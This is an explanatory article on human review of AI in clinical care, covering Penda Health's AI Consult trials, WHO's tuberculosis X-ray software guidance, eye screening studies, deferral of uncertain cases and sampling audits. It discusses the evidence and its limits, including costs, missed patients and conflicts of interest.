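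A high error rate makes it much easier for a check to help. In the residual-error formula, e now stands for the officer's error rate, d for the share of the officer's errors that an alert leads them to correct, and f for the share of correct decisions that an alert leads them to spoil. For the check to help in the invented X-ray clinic, d has to be more than 19 times f. With treatment errors in 57% of visits, d only has to be more than about three-quarters of f. So it makes sense to have the AI check the person if the person makes more of the mistakes and the AI can recognise them.

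AI Consult could detect some of them. The table shows how often the panel found an error in a part of the visit, grouped by the last colour AI Consult gave that part. It includes visits by officers without the tool, because the AI also checked their notes but did not show them the results.

| Last colour | What an officer with the tool sees | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|---|
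| Green | A tick | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | A bell, which the officer may ignore | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | A pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge | 46.2% | 68.1% |

Errors were more common in treatment plans that ended on yellow or red, but a third of those that ended on green also contained an error, and an officer who sees a green tick has little reason to check the plan again.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the overall result. First, OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis, and all but one of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random allocation and blinded ratings limit the influence of these interests but do not remove it. Second, the panel saw only notes. By the end, officers with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others, and the panel may have mistaken better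 records for better care.

Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it. In six hours of back-to-back visits, an officer would see about 22 patients instead of 28, which matters if others are waiting.

### Red alerts that had little effect

Penda's managers tracked the share of visits that were "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the visit was red. At the start, the share was 35% to 40% whether or not officers could see the alerts. A clinic that bought the tool and did nothing else might have stayed at that level, with little change in its care.

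Penda looked for the causes and found that the system had slowed down as more officers used it, so alerts often arrived too late. Engineers fixed this. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Managers coached them to write during the visit, appointed a strong colleague at each clinic to help the others, and showed each officer how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'.

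The rate then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Officers with AI Consult made 4% fewer treatment errors than the others in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% fewer afterwards. The study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the faster software, because Penda introduced them within weeks of each other. The coaching also didn't work for everyone, as the rates of the officers who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

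Officers also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool and hardly changed among those without it.

Managers can misuse the left-in-red rate. An officer can clear a red alert by changing the treatment or just by rewording the notes, and either one lowers the rate. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. If a manager pressed that officer to lower the rate, such a patient could get worse care.

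Penda's reviewers thought AI Consult might have prevented two deaths in the study. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer did not have the tool. The AI had flagged the danger in the background, where nobody could see it. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose officer had the tool. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another assessment of the child's breathing, but it is unclear whether the officer saw them, because alerts did not reliably appear that early in the rollout.

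### Counting what happened to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the trial that followed. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family doctors judged these events without knowing which officers had the tool.

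Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this ratio means roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool.

AI Consult looks slightly harmful in the raw figures but helpful in the adjusted one, probably because the two groups of patients were spread differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer who had the tool and 401 saw one who didn't. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker or more likely to come back, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics.

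An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose that treatment at clinic A fails for 4% of patients without the tool and 3% with it. At clinic B, it fails for 2% without the tool and 1.5% with it. Officers with the tool see 3,000 patients at A and 1,000 at B, so they have 90 + 15 = 105 failures, or 2.6%. Officers without it see 1,000 at A and 3,000 at B, so they have 40 + 60 = 100 failures, or 2.5%. The tool looks worse overall, although it prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic.

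The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model, and its interval includes 1, meaning no difference. The trial did not show that patients benefited. It had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that officers can ignore. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

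Six patients died during the AI Consult trial and 27 went to hospital. Independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool, but the numbers are too small to show that it is as safe as ordinary care.

Some features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could exchange ideas. Penda had used an earlier version of AI Consult since February 2024, so some officers without the tool may already have learned from it. The trial added no incentives for officers to use the advice, whereas coaching was a large part of the earlier rollout.

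Reviewers who read a sample of notes from 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of the notes higher when officers had AI Consult, with an odds ratio of about 1.7 for each. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time seen in the rollout may be avoidable.

Prescribing changed much less. Among patients with a high temperature, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial also found no clear difference in incorrect malaria treatment. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents per patient it cost to use the AI. However, the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the 4 cents excluded the cost of building and maintaining the system.

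The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

The reversed arrangement still includes a human check, because an officer who receives a red alert has to judge whether the AI is right. Researchers planted the errors in the Pakistani vignette trial, but studies in African clinics have measured how staff respond to the AI's own errors.

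In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 Penda visits from July to September 2024. At the time, officers had to press a button to get advice. The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). Officers adopted 67 of these (58%), 25 fully and 42 partly. The panel also found 547 visits in which the officer's first notes raised a safety concern. The AI's advice led officers to remove the risk, fully or partly, in only 118 of these (22%).

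Officers' apparent preference for bad advice over good may partly reflect what they had already written. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the recommendations that the panel considered most serious and found that many had endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer could therefore be counted as following bad advice without changing anything, whereas following good advice usually required more work. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

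Some of the AI's mistakes were easy for the officer to catch. It read "FGC" in one set of notes as female genital circumcision, when the officer had meant "fair general condition". It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. An officer who has examined the patient and written the notes has information the AI lacks, as did the hotline workers in Allegheny County who had heard the call.

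In the later trial, the larger problem was that officers often did not fully follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 284 of the officers' 1,000 responses justified. Of the 716 it considered unjustified, at least 634 were responses to advice it had rated safe and appropriate.

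*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with 21 community health extension workers in Kano, Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma and usually work under a nurse or doctor, but in understaffed public clinics they may be the main provider. For each of 660 patients, a worker wrote a plan, received comments from an AI and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient. In the part of the study where the plans' labels were properly randomised, the doctor also rated both plans without being told which was the revised one.

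The AI made about 3.8 suggestions per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's own plan, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. The workers followed about 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so they avoided most of the bad advice mainly by rejecting most advice of either kind.

The workers reported that the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans, and that share did not fall significantly after the revisions. In one case the AI advised a worker to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria medicine. The comparison of suggestions has limits, because the doctor's plan could also be wrong and the researchers used another AI model, GPT-5,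 to classify the suggestions.

The same study casts some doubt on the gains at Penda. Academic doctors reviewed the notes for 59 patients, chosen because the on-site doctor had seen serious potential harm in the original plan or a large change after the revision. The academic doctors found clearly fewer errors in the revised plans, but the on-site doctors, who had met the patients, found no significant difference. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right, especially about uncontrolled high blood pressure, which seems to explain much of the disagreement. But both Penda studies also measured the quality of care from written notes, so some of the improvement there may have been in the notes rather than in the care itself.

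The workers' notes also limited the AI in Kano. When the researchers gave it the doctor's description of the patient instead, its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the worker's plan further from the doctor's.

Penda's studies used GPT-4o, which newer models outperform. A better model would probably give bad advice less often, but clinical officers would still have to act on the good advice.

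### Poor images and slow connections

A tool can also fail before anyone has to judge its advice. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used AI to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for around 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed the retina and assessed the image before sending it to an eye doctor, but they found that nurses' ability to assess the images varied.

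The AI was supposed to give an answer during the visit, but poor images, slow internet connections and the nurses' existing workload made this difficult. If the software can't read a dark photograph, a nurse has to take another one or refer the patient without a result.

Google had developed the software and carried out the study with Thailand's health ministry, according to its *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problems. In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, retina specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure, so the check depended on staff who were scarce in Thailand.

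In *Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system*, Kamau, Mbugua and colleagues (2026) found that the main barrier to a tool for chronic diseases in Kiambu County, Kenya, was how it fitted into daily work, rather than clinicians' reluctance to use AI. They recommend replacing paper records with electronic ones. AI Consult also needs electronic records, since it can only check notes that an officer has typed. Penda has had them since 2017, so it is a poor guide to what would happen in a public clinic that still uses paper.

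### A warning that nobody has to answer

In Think Global Health, a doctor recalls an emergency in 2016 at a hospital in rural Cambodia, where the doctor ran the obstetrics and gynaecology department. After a woman gave birth, staff noticed severe swelling and thought a second baby was coming, but the swelling was a large and growing collection of blood. A colleague tried for more than two hours to stop the bleeding before calling the doctor, who lived minutes away. The woman barely survived.

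The hospital was not using AI. The doctor argues that an AI warning would not have helped, because the hospital had never clearly defined when a midwife should call someone more senior. A warning "would just fade away" if nobody with authority was watching for it. This may be too pessimistic, since an alert might have corrected the midwife's misreading of the swelling. But the colleague trying to stop the bleeding already knew about it, so better detection would not have shortened those two hours, though a rule to call for help after ten minutes might have.

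Penda's clinical officers can order tests, prescribe and refer patients themselves, so a red alert reaches someone who can act on it. If a midwife needs a doctor's decision, the hospital would also have to name a doctor who must respond and make sure one is on duty at night.

### Where the capable person is still needed

When the AI checks the clinician's work instead of the reverse, the clinic still needs a capable clinician, but earlier in the visit. The clinical officer has to examine the patient, record the right facts and make a reasonable plan before the AI has anything to check, and then judge the AI's objections. This is more demanding than clicking "approve", but it requires a general clinician with three years of training rather than a radiologist, and a poor country can train many more clinical officers than radiologists.

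The arrangement is also safer in one respect when the check fails. If AI Consult misses a mistake or the officer ignores an alert, the patient usually receives the care the officer would have given anyway, whereas in the invented clinic an X-ray error that the reviewer misses becomes the patient's result. The main danger at Penda is that wrong advice will make a good plan worse, and the officer is the only person in the room who can prevent that. Kenya's medical device regulator decided AI Consult was outside its remit, so officers could not rely on a regulator's review of the tool either.

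Reversing the order, so that the AI checks a human's decision, works only where someone can make that decision. A nurse who can't read a chest X-ray can't write a reading for the AI to check. The nurse can still examine the patient, write notes and have software look for gaps in them, but the X-ray needs either a reader somewhere else or software good enough to use without one.

Managers also take over part of the reviewer's job. At Penda, they could track the alerts of 57 officers without re-reading every visit, a much more efficient use of scarce staff. The alerts had little effect until managers began tracking them. But the managers' main measure covered only problems that the AI had found. The errors in visits that the AI had given a green tick were found because 108 doctors read a random sample of the notes.

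## What studies of AI used without a reviewer for each case show

In March 2021 WHO said that programmes "may" use software "in place of human readers" to interpret chest X-rays, but only for tuberculosis. The recommendation applies to people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO advises screening for the disease. It is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

It covers screening and triage. In screening, health workers X-ray people who have not come for help, of whom fewer than 5% typically have tuberculosis. In triage, they X-ray people who have come to a health facility, to decide who needs further tests. About 10% to 20% of these patients have tuberculosis. The invented clinic, with 20 cases among 200 patients, is doing triage.

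Either way, the software's result only determines who gets another test. Patients it flags give a sputum sample for a molecular test such as Xpert, which detects the bacterium's genetic material and uses one cartridge per test. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a repost of a WHO notice, repeats that nobody should start treatment based on the software's result alone.

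If the software flags 22 patients a day, six of them wrongly, the clinic would use 22 sputum test cartridges a day. The test would probably clear the six false alarms more reliably than a clinician could, even with five minutes per image. But the clinic would still miss the four patients with tuberculosis whom the software cleared, because nobody would test them. To find them, the clinic would have to set the software to flag more people.

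### What WHO based its decision on

WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes three independent evaluations that each covered the products CAD4TB, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR. The expert panel did not know which product was which. The evaluators set each product to detect 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, then compared its specificity with that of human X-ray readers in the same studies.

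Results for both human readers and software varied widely between settings, and the two ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference between them. Panel members said the comparison might underrate the software, because in many places general practitioners with no training in radiology read the X-rays, and they may be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations.

The main drawback was that the software checked only for tuberculosis, while a radiologist might notice a tumour on the same image. So the clinic shouldn't tell a patient cleared of tuberculosis by the software that the X-ray is normal. Under WHO's definition of triage, people with a negative result are investigated for other illnesses, and a nurse can at least begin that by asking about symptoms. The recommendation also doesn't cover children under 15 or tuberculosis outside the lungs, and WHO did not know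 whether it would hold for X-rays on film.

### Cartridges against missed patients

The software gives each image a score, for example from 0 to 100, and the user chooses the threshold score above which a patient gets a sputum test. A lower threshold finds more patients and uses more test cartridges.

The best data on this trade-off come from Dhaka, Bangladesh. In *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, Qin, Ahmed and colleagues ran five AI products on the X-rays of 23,954 people who had attended three screening centres between 2014 and 2016. Everyone had also taken an Xpert test, whatever their X-ray looked like, and 15.3% had tuberculosis. The software's makers had no part in the study's design or analysis.

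The table applies some of their results to 1,000 such people, 153 of whom have tuberculosis. Like the study, it assumes Xpert is always right, although Xpert misses some cases.

| Who gets a sputum test | Cartridges used | Patients found | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 153 | 0 |
| People flagged by qXR, set to 92.6% sensitivity | 396 | 142 | 11 |
| People flagged by qXR, set to 90% sensitivity | 355 | 138 | 15 |
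| People flagged by JF CXR-1, threshold 0.8 | 513 | 142 | 11 |
| People flagged by InferRead DR, threshold 0.8 | 95 | 54 | 99 |

Moving qXR from the stricter setting to the more generous one takes about 40 more cartridges and finds four more patients. At $20 a test, an illustrative price that WHO uses, each extra patient costs $200 to find, which seems cheap for an infectious disease that can kill. When the threshold was strict enough to cut the number of tests by two thirds, the products' sensitivity was between 80% and 88%, so they would miss 18 to 31 of the 153 patients.

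Testing everyone would find the 15 missed patients, but a clinic with only 355 cartridges can't do that. If it gave the cartridges out at random, it would find about 54 patients instead of 138. Asking about symptoms would hardly help it choose whom to test, since 98.4% of the people in Dhaka had at least one symptom.

The last two rows show why a clinic can't copy a threshold from another product. At a threshold of 0.8, JF CXR-1 found 93% of the cases and InferRead DR found 35%.

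Three Bangladeshi radiologists had also read the images. Counting only the X-rays they marked as highly suggestive of tuberculosis, their sensitivity was 38.9% and their specificity was 88.9%. At the same sensitivity, every product's specificity was 4.6 to 9 percentage points higher. The radiologists weren't rushed, since they read only 15 to 20 images a day, but they knew only the patients' age and sex. Someone who reads X-rays less accurately than the software and has no other information about the patient is a poor choice to check its results.

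All five products did worse in people over 60 and in people with a history of tuberculosis. A clinic with many such patients should expect more mistakes than the table shows.

### Testing the software where it will work

WHO found that the same product at the same threshold could perform very differently in different places, so it says calibrating the threshold for each setting and population is essential. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* describes how a programme can do this. The programme X-rays a group of its own patients, gives all of them a sputum test regardless of the software's score, and works out how many cases each possible threshold would have missed.

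The number of confirmed cases it needs depends on the sensitivity it expects, *s*, and on how precise an estimate it wants. For a margin of 5 percentage points either way, the sample size is:

1.96² × s(1 − s) / 0.05²

With an expected sensitivity of 90%, that comes to 138 people with tuberculosis. To find them in the invented clinic, where one patient in ten has the disease, staff would have to test 1,380 people. The clinic would see that many in seven days, but the cartridges would cost $27,600 at $20 each. In a screening campaign where 2% of people have the disease, staff would have to test 6,900. A small clinic can't afford this, but a national programme could do the study once for many similar clinics. People would then do the careful work in the study instead of on each of the 200 daily images.

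A local pilot can change the threshold a lot. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* reports that researchers running a survey in rural South Africa first set CAD4TB's threshold at 60, the figure published studies suggested, then lowered it to 25 after a pilot with 1,090 people. They wanted to find as much disease as possible, and at 25 the software picked up 85% of the X-rays on which a radiologist saw abnormal lungs. That figure measures agreement with the radiologist, not the share of tuberculosis cases found, so a programme that copied their method would still not know how many cases it missed.

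A programme can also use calibration to work out how many cartridges to buy. If qXR kept its Dhaka accuracy in a campaign where 2% of people had tuberculosis, it would flag 270 people in every 1,000, and 18 of them would have the disease. The programme would use 15 cartridges for each patient found, compared with fewer than three in Dhaka. qXR might also be less accurate in such a campaign, because screening tends to find earlier disease that is harder to see.

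### What has happened since 2021

*Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays* tested a newer version of CAD4TB on 1,392 adults with symptoms at health facilities in Lesotho and South Africa. Nearly half had HIV and a quarter had previously had tuberculosis, both of which make X-rays harder to read. The software detected tuberculosis as well as an expert radiologist. At 90% sensitivity, its specificity was 68.2%, just below WHO's 70% target for a triage test. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) described the data on community screening as limited.

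WHO has begun to judge individual products. According to EATG, WHO approved six products in June 2025, after an independent assessment on a validation platform run by FIND, a diagnostics organisation in Geneva. It still did not recommend the software for children under 15. In 2026 WHO started a pilot of prequalification, a fuller assessment that buyers in poorer countries can rely on. WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices* accepts tuberculosis software only if the manufacturer intends it to replace human readers.

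Draft requirements that WHO (2024) published beforehand exclude software that only assists a human reader. Manufacturers have to test their product on images from at least two regions of the world that they did not use to train it, and compare it with at least three radiologists and with laboratory results. They should also consider a field study with the staff who will use it. This is nearly the opposite of the American exemption for decision-support software, which lets a supplier avoid regulation by relying on a human reader.

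Under the draft, trained radiographers would still take the X-rays, judge whether they are clear enough and spot things like implants that could cause the software to make errors. A clinic without a radiologist may be able to staff those jobs.

### When a radiologist has to agree

Requiring a doctor to confirm each suspected case before anyone used a test cartridge on it might still make a health ministry feel safer, but data from Yichang, in central China, suggest that this could have drawbacks. In *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran JF CXR-1 retrospectively on the X-rays of 93,319 patients at 39 county and township facilities and compared its results with the reports radiologists had written at the time. Laboratories had confirmed tuberculosis in 273 of the patients.

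| Rule for treating an X-ray as suspicious | Patients flagged | Confirmed cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist suspects tuberculosis | 679 | 70 (25.6%) |
| Software flags it | 13,515 | 229 (83.9%) |
| Both agree | 638 | 70 (25.6%) |
| Either one flags it | 13,556 | 229 (83.9%) |

The radiologists found no patients that the software had missed. A human check that required their agreement would have missed 159 of the 229 people with tuberculosis whom the software detected.

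Following up only the people the radiologists suspected would also have required far fewer tests. The software flagged 59 people for each confirmed case, while the radiologists flagged fewer than ten. At $20 a test, following up everyone the software flagged would have cost about $270,000 over the three years, compared with less than $14,000 for those the radiologists flagged.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists. Jiang and colleagues counted a report as suspecting tuberculosis only if its conclusion named the disease, so a radiologist who saw an infection and advised more tests would have counted as missing it. Some X-rays were also taken months before the diagnosis. The researchers ran the software later, so its results did not affect anyone's care. Some people it flagged may have had unconfirmed tuberculosis, in which case it did better than the table shows.

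Even so, the study is the clearest example of a human check that saves money but leaves patients undiagnosed. A ministry may have to limit testing to stay within its budget, but raising the AI's score threshold would be a better way to do so. If the programme had followed up only scores above 0.75, it would have tested 4,618 people and found 189 cases, well over twice as many as the radiologists found.

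### Screening eyes without an eye doctor

The evidence for standalone eye screening is of a different kind, because the manufacturer had to meet targets fixed in advance. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial of IDx-DR in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. IDx-DR was the first device the FDA allowed to make a decision without a clinician. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten American primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed a retina took the pictures after four hours' training. An independent reading centre then graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's results.

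IDx-DR achieved a sensitivity of 87.2%, against a target of more than 85%, and a specificity of 90.7%, against a target of more than 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the device, which is a good reason for having targets and outside graders.

In a group of 1,000 patients of whom 200 have the disease, software this accurate would refer 174 of them and about 74 healthy people. An eye doctor would see 248 patients instead of 1,000 and would correct the false alarms. The 26 missed patients would be told to come back in a year. Because the disease usually gets worse slowly, that visit would give many of them a second chance to be detected, if they keep the appointment.

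Those figures leave out patients whose photographs the software could not read. The software checks image quality first and, if a photograph is too poor, prompts the operator to retake it, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If that fails, the patient needs to see an eye doctor. In the trial, the software produced a result for 96.1% of patients. In the Thai clinics that Beede and colleagues studied, Google's software rejected 21% of 1,838 images during the first six months. The first figure counts patients and the second counts images, but the gap is large enough to concern clinics with poor lighting and old cameras. Poor images should be rejected, but clinics using a device sold as needing no specialist may still need one for a fifth of the images.

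Later studies of accuracy in poorer countries are encouraging. In 2025, Brant and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* on Google's eye software, which had screened more than 600,000 people in India. Specialists regraded a small sample and found that the software had caught about 97% of the severe cases, with a specificity of about 96%. Catching severe disease is easier than catching all disease, so these figures don't show that Google's software is better than IDx-DR.

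In Rwanda, Mathenge and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in *Ophthalmology Science* in 2022, with 275 people who needed a referral to an eye clinic. Half received the AI's result immediately, and the others waited three to five days for a person to grade their photographs. In the first group 51.5% went to the clinic, compared with 39.6% in the second. A human check that takes several days can therefore do harm, even if the reviewer is very good, because fewer patients act on the referral.

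Nearly half of the people who got an immediate answer didn't go to an eye doctor. If software detects 87% of people with the disease and 51.5% of those detected attend, 45% of all people with the disease reach an eye doctor. Raising the sensitivity to 97% would bring that to 50%, while getting three quarters of referred patients to attend would bring it to 65%. A clinic with one spare hour a day would probably do more good by phoning people who missed their appointments than by rechecking photographs the software had read.

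An American trial of 164 children and young adults with diabetes found a bigger effect (Wolf and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2024). Everyone offered an AI eye exam during their diabetes visit had one, but only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor went within six months. Of those with a worrying AI result, 64% then saw a specialist.

### Passing on the difficult cases

Most of these systems refer some cases to a person, which computer scientists call deferral. In the simplest case, the software defers because it can't produce an answer, such as when a photograph is too dark. It can also defer when its answer would be too unreliable, which requires an estimate of how often it is wrong on similar cases.

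When staff are limited, it makes sense to send reviewers the cases where a person would reduce the expected harm most. That depends on how likely the software is to be wrong, how likely the person is to do better, and how much damage the mistake would cause. In the invented clinic, a perfect reviewer checking 12 random results would catch, on average, 0.6 of the day's ten errors. If four of the errors were among the 12 results the software was least sure of, checking those instead would catch all four and reduce the error rate from 5% to 3%.

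The scores from Yichang give an idea of where a reader's time is best spent:

| Software's score | Patients | Confirmed cases | Patients per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 4,618 | 189 | 24 |
| Above 0.35, up to 0.75 | 8,897 | 40 | 222 |
| 0.35 or lower | 79,804 | 44 | 1,814 |

Patients in the top group could go straight to a sputum test. Testing everyone in the middle group at $20 each would cost about $4,400 per case found, so a programme might ask a radiologist to pick out the more suspicious images first. The radiologist would have about eight images a day to read from all 39 facilities combined, which would take about 40 minutes of careful reading. The 44 patients in the bottom group would go home without anyone looking at their images. No deferral rule based on the score can help people whom the software confidently gets wrong.

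The radiologist might not pick the right patients, since the original radiologists found so few. A simpler task may help. *Applicability of artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection (AI–CAD) for pulmonary tuberculosis* calculates the effect of having a person read only the X-rays that the software flagged and rule out only those that looked normal. The reader would see 21% of the images, sputum tests would fall to 15% of the original number, and the programme would still find 96% of the patients with a positive Xpert test. With a lower threshold for flagging, the reader would see 37% of the images and the programme would find 98% of these patients. The loss may be this small because the reader only has to remove the software's obvious mistakes and doesn't have to recognise tuberculosis.

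Such estimates often rest on few patients. Melendez, Hogeweg and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of an automated system for tuberculosis detection on chest radiographs*, found that software could spare readers more than half of the normal X-rays in a screening programme while still passing on 95% of the tuberculosis cases. Only 87 people had tuberculosis among the 38,961 X-rays taken, so the software would have missed about four of them, and missing two or three more would have lowered the 95% figure noticeably.

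Deferring difficult cases works only if someone is available to read them. Otherwise, those patients get no results. The number of deferred cases may also jump when a faulty X-ray machine makes many images hard to read at once. If the clinic's software rejected 21% of its images, 42 patients a day would need a reader, but the clinician has time for only 12.

A clinic without a specialist therefore has to decide beforehand what a deferred case gets instead. For suspected tuberculosis, a nurse can arrange a sputum test. For an unreadable eye photograph, staff could try again with drops and then refer the patient. Where neither option exists, a reader in another city may be able to help if the connection is good enough. Staff should not treat "no result" as "nothing wrong", a dangerous mistake that is easy to make in a busy clinic.

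### Fewer readings in Sweden

The strongest test of allocating reviewers' time according to risk comes from Sweden, which has plenty of radiologists by world standards. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in its breast screening programme. In a trial of about 106,000 women, researchers randomly assigned half to a different arrangement, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest score.

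Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening with the software and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. The interim results had shown that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software, or about 1.1 per woman instead of two.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. A better measure is how often cancers are found between screenings. These cancers were 12% less common with the software, but chance could explain the difference. The trial does make it unlikely that halving the readings for most women led to many more missed cancers.

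Radiologists still read every scan, so the AI was not used alone. The result supports removing a second expert when the risk is low, but it is not direct evidence for removing the only one. The study also can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks on the images. A district with no radiologist can't use the Swedish arrangement, but for an understaffed service that has some, the evidence for it is much better than any evidence for giving every image the same few seconds.

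### Reports that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, a Lithuanian program, issues reports on normal chest X-rays by itself. To do this, it must rule out every kind of abnormality, a much wider task than looking for tuberculosis. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Plesner and colleagues tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It classified 99.1% of the abnormal images as abnormal, whereas the radiologists had identified 72.3% in their original reports.

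Because of that caution, the AI cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which would have given radiologists about 8% less to read. In the invented clinic, the same reduction would remove 16 of the day's 200 images and leave 184 for a clinician who has time for 12. In the Danish hospitals 72% of the images were abnormal, so the reduction could be larger among mostly healthy people, as in a screening programme.

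ChestLink also cleared ten abnormal X-rays out of 1,100. That is a small share, but one of the ten showed something critical. A patient with any of these X-rays would have received a normal report and no further test, so the mistake would have been harder to correct than a false alarm in tuberculosis triage. The researchers ran the software on old images, so the study could not show what happens to such patients.

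### When leaving out the reviewer is defensible

None of these studies compared software used alone with the same software plus an 18-second human check. But if a hurried reviewer changes almost nothing, dropping the check reduces accuracy very little and frees the reviewer's hour for other work. A clinic that says openly that nobody reviews each result also avoids giving its staff false comfort.

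That argument must also require evidence that the software works, or it would justify almost anything. Tuberculosis and eye screening have such evidence largely because the software answers one narrow question, and a sputum test or an expert grader can establish the right answer for thousands of people. The people running a programme can therefore know that it will miss 15 patients in 153 and decide whether that is acceptable.

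The steps that follow the software's result matter as much. A false alarm leads to a sputum test or an eye exam, not to months of unnecessary drugs. Patients the software misses have less protection. Someone with diabetes may be screened again next year, but a patient with a cough may go home and infect their family. Standalone use is therefore easier to defend where the programme sets a low threshold for flagging patients and tells everyone it clears to return if they don't get better.

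Accuracy elsewhere isn't enough either, and the South African researchers had to lower their threshold from 60 to 25. A clinic that installs software with the default setting, has no cartridges and never tests it on local patients can't assume it will match the results from Dhaka. For that clinic, standalone use may be no safer than the nominal check, though it at least avoids the pretence of human review. Accuracy can also change over time, so sampling audits are necessary after launch.

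Open-ended advice from a language model is much harder to use in this way. The doctors who judged the care at Penda Health and in Kano often disagreed about what counted as an error. If experts can't agree on the right answer, nobody can measure the software's sensitivity. There is also no single threshold to adjust, and a local study would have to cover every illness patients might have. Staff may discover that an antibiotic was wrong only if the patient returns.

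None of this shows that a language model would give worse advice than an overworked clinician. But a clinic can't tell from a good average score on written cases which of today's patients got bad advice, or which safeguard will catch it.

A developer could narrow the model's task, for example to deciding only whether a child with a fever has to see a doctor the same day. Researchers could then count how many of the children the model referred were seriously ill, and visit some of those it sent home to see whether they had recovered. That would take months and be expensive, but a clinic without a doctor could use the resulting figure.

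## Safeguards that test the system instead of each case

The clinician in the invented clinic can read 12 of the day's 200 X-rays carefully. Those readings correct only 0.6 errors on average, but if the clinic picks the images at random, it can also use the readings to estimate how often the software is wrong. Carefully and independently re-examining a random sample in this way is called a sampling audit.

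If the software gets a share p of its cases wrong, the chance that n random cases contain at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the error rate is 5%, the clinician has a 95% chance of finding at least one error by reading 59 cases. At five minutes each, this takes just under five hours, so the clinician could do it in the spare hours of one working week. If the error rate is 1%, the same chance of finding an error requires 299 cases and about five weeks.

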